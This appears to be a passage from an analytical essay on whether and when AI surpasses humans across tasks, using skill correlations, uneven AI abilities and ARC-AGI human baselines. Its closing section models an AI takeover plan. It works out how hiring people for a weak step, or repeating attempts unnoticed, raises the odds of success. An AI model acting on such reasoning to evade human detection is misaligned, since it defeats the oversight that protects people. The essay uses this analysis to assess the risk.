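If the correlation between tasks is 0.6, fewer than one person in 700 has a better average than the system, but nearly one in five beats it on at least one task. Few people are outstanding at everything, so a system that is very good at every task has a higher average than almost anyone.

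These figures probably understate how many people would beat the system at some task, because the correlations come from tests of things that most people have learned a little about. At work people specialise, and someone who spends ten years training as a surgeon can't spend the same ten years on tax law. Suppose each of the 100 tasks is a trade, a different 1% of people practise each one, and they always beat outsiders. A system at the 99th percentile of the whole population would then beat all the outsiders in each trade and lose to everyone who practises it. Everyone would beat it at their own trade, compared with the 63% who would beat it at some task if skills were unrelated.

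AI also won't exceed all humans at every task until it does so at the task that takes it longest. If AI needed less than a year to get from the 99th percentile to the top at 95 of the 100 tasks, people would still be ahead at the other five. One of those could be like draughts, where that progress took about three decades.

### Uneven ability

Unlike the system discussed so far, no real AI is equally good at everything. The forum post *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI* describes asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and getting 401. The same model could write Python code and write in dozens of languages. The writer could not imagine any upbringing that would produce a person with this mix of abilities.

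An average can hide such a mix. If people's scores on 100 tasks had a correlation of 0.6 with each other, a system that was 5 SD above the human average on 50 tasks and 1.4 SD below it on the other 50 would have an average score at about the 99th percentile. More than 90% of people would still beat it at each of its 50 weaker tasks.

Particular weaknesses may not last long. A commenter under the post gave the 269-word task to OpenAI's o3, which succeeded. The author replied that the boundary between what a model can and can't do is surprisingly sharp, regardless of which failures the next model fixes.

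Alexander had earlier suggested that uneven ability might explain why AI takes so long to cross the human range. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, he guessed that self-driving cars were already much better than people at judging distances and reacting quickly, but much worse at coping with ice or with animals running into the road, which would put their overall driving somewhere between that of the worst and best human drivers. Chess was similar, since people could still find weaknesses in programs long after Deep Blue, and a person working with a computer could beat either alone. Alexander believed this happened, but was still surprised that the average of superhuman and subhuman abilities so often fell within the human range.

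A simple model makes it less surprising. Suppose that driving has ten equally important parts, and that people who are good at one part are equally good at the others. An AI is 8 SD above the average person at each part it has mastered and 8 SD below at each part it hasn't. Its overall score rises by 1.6 SD with each new part:

| Parts mastered | Overall score, in SD from the average person |
|---|---|
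| 1 | −6.4, below every human |
| 2 | −4.8 |
| 5 | 0 |
| 7 | +3.2, above the 99th percentile |
| 8 | +4.8 |
| 9 | +6.4, above every human |

The AI's average performance stays within the human range from the second part to the eighth, although it never does any single part at a human level. The average starts far below that range and ends far above it, so it has to pass through, and it does so slowly if developers solve one part at a time. Selection may also contribute. A commenter on Alexander's essay pointed out that people only hold contests between humans and computers where both sides have a chance, so nobody organises one in compiling spreadsheets.

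In this model, an AI gets from the 99th percentile to the top by mastering two more parts of the task. If these are driving on ice and avoiding animals, and each takes three years to master, the AI needs six years. That time depends little on how close human drivers are to one another in skill.

### Whether one scale makes sense

If abilities are this uneven, it may be a mistake to rank people and AI on a single scale. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are vast numbers of possible goals and environments, and there is no neutral way to decide how much each should count. Two equally reasonable formulas might therefore give the same system very different scores, such as 3.56 under one and a far higher or lower number under the other.

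The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose an AI scores 90 on mathematics and 30 on understanding pictures, while a person scores 50 and 60. If the two skills count equally, the AI leads by an average of 60 to 55. If pictures count twice as much as mathematics, the person leads by 57 to 50.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also consider "human-level intelligence" a poor standard. People stopped treating chess as a high point of intellect once machines mastered it, and the standard favours whatever humans are good at. They call AI a "strange intelligence", meaning that its strengths and failures don't follow the human pattern. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle makes an error no person would make, but people fall for optical illusions and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Similarly, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that an AI has the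 other abilities that tend to go with that score in people.

This is a serious objection to Yudkowsky's line from the mouse to Einstein, which assumes that such an ordering exists. It is much weaker against a claim about one task, such as chess, where we can rank players by their results without deciding how much chess matters.

In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, Alexander answers that intelligence is a useful concept in the same way as strength. Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother by almost any test, but whether he is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may depend on whether they box or lift weights. Strength is still a useful word because different kinds of strength are correlated. The correlation between grip strength in a person's two hands is 0.76, only slightly higher than the correlation between the two parts of the SAT.

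Such correlations exist partly because different tasks have parts in common. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, compare two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the route to each shop, and Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can drive to places she has never been, avoid traffic or even help design the streets of another town. Yudkowsky and Soares think some mental skills are like Beth's map, useful in many situations, though they admit nobody has a formal theory of how this works. If they are right, an AI that improved at planning or at noticing its own mistakes would improve at hundreds of tasks at once.

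Test results for language models fit this account. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) attributes 79.4% of the variation among leading models to a single component, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* puts the figure at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. These shares are higher than the 40 to 60% usually found in people.

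However, they don't show that the models have an even mix of abilities. Suppose every new model gains ten points on both arithmetic and reading clocks, but the first model was 80 points better than people at arithmetic and 40 points worse at clocks. The two scores would be perfectly correlated across models, and the next three models would still be worse than people at clocks. A high correlation shows that the better models are better at most things, but not how each ability compares with people's.

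Even among models, a single score misses some differences in ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the capability score behind the forecast for October 2027, cites an analysis that found a second component, which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. This profile is common in Anthropic's Claude models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge.

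A single scale is good enough to say that a 2026 model is more capable than a 2023 one, or that Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but it is too crude to determine when AI will surpass every human. According to Alexander, Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test. That is the 99th percentile, so about 82 million people would score higher than him, even though he was the best chess player in the world.

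### Which humans set the human level

The ARC-AGI tests show how much a comparison can depend on which people take part, even when everyone does the same task. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The third version consists of small games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has paid hundreds of members of the public to try them.

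| Test | Whose performance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public questions | Average of 1,729 online workers | 64% |
| ARC-AGI-1, private questions | The better of two testers | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-1, private questions | The same two testers combined | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private questions | Average tester | 53% or lower |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Panel: at least two testers solved each task | 100% |
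| ARC-AGI-3, 25 public games | Average attempt | 42% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Panel: at least two testers solved each game | 100% |

An early version of o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1, and 88% with much more computing power. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes this as passing the "nominal human baseline" for the first time. Both scores are well above the online workers' average, although the questions were different. Both are below the 97% and 98% that *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports for the two private testers.

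The gap is wider on ARC-AGI-2. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calls the official leaderboard misleading because its 100% human score comes from a panel, and the post's author knows of nobody who has scored 100% alone. The post estimates that GPT-5.2, at 52.9%, had passed the average tester. Google's Gemini Deep Think later scored 85%, far above the average tester but still below the panel.

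A panel can look perfect even if none of its members is outstanding. ARC Prize reports that about nine or ten people tried each ARC-AGI-2 task. If ten people each have an even chance of solving a task, at least two of them will succeed 99% of the time:

1 − 11 × 0.5^10 ≈ 0.99

ARC Prize also left out tasks that too few people solved, so the panel's score is 100% by design. But the average may understate what people can do. Testers had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each task they solved, so they had a financial incentive to skip hard ones.

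ARC Prize changed the human standard for ARC-AGI-3 after publishing the test. The benchmark originally compared the number of moves an AI needed on each level with the number the second-best human player needed. It now uses the median player because luck affected the second-best result too much, according to *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. An AI that scores 100% has matched or beaten the median player's efficiency on every level, but the best players may still be much more efficient.

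None of these standards is the 99th percentile. Around ten people tried most of the games, and identifying the top 1% takes a sample of at least 100.

### What the argument about risk needs

An AI needs only one skill to pose some dangers. One that excels at breaking into computer networks could do great damage even if it drove badly and couldn't count words. It might not need to be better than the best human hacker, since thousands of copies could attack at once.

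The larger worry is that AI could take control away from people, which would require many skills. The newsletter essay *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* defines artificial general intelligence as the point at which nobody can find anything people do better than AI, but concedes that the argument about risk doesn't depend on AI reaching that point. Chimpanzees are still better than people at some mental tasks, yet their survival depends on what people decide. An AI could have the same kind of advantage over people even if millions of them were still better than it at something.

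Whether a weakness protects people depends on whether the AI can work around it. A commenter on the essay expects even very capable AIs to be bad at some things but to learn to avoid them, as people turn on the light when they enter a dark room. An AI that is poor at arithmetic can use a calculator, and one without hands can pay someone to do physical work. A commenter on the post about intelligence graphs raises the possibility that a hostile AI with uneven abilities would make serious mistakes that give people a chance to stop it.

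An AI's weakness at one step of a harmful plan is good protection only if people control that step or notice the failures. Suppose a plan has ten necessary steps, and an AI succeeds 99% of the time at each of nine steps and 10% of the time at the last. The whole plan works about 9% of the time. If the AI can hire someone who succeeds at the last step 90% of the time, this rises to 82%. If it can't, but can try the plan 20 times without anyone noticing, it has an 85% chance of succeeding at least once.

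Of the four claims, the one about whole jobs is closest to what the argument about takeover requires, because a job includes the steps AI does badly as well as those it does well. The claim about the average over many tasks is the least useful, since the average can be high while AI lacks a necessary skill. The argument doesn't require AI to beat people at every task, so people could have much less time to prepare than AI takes to pass the last human at the last task.
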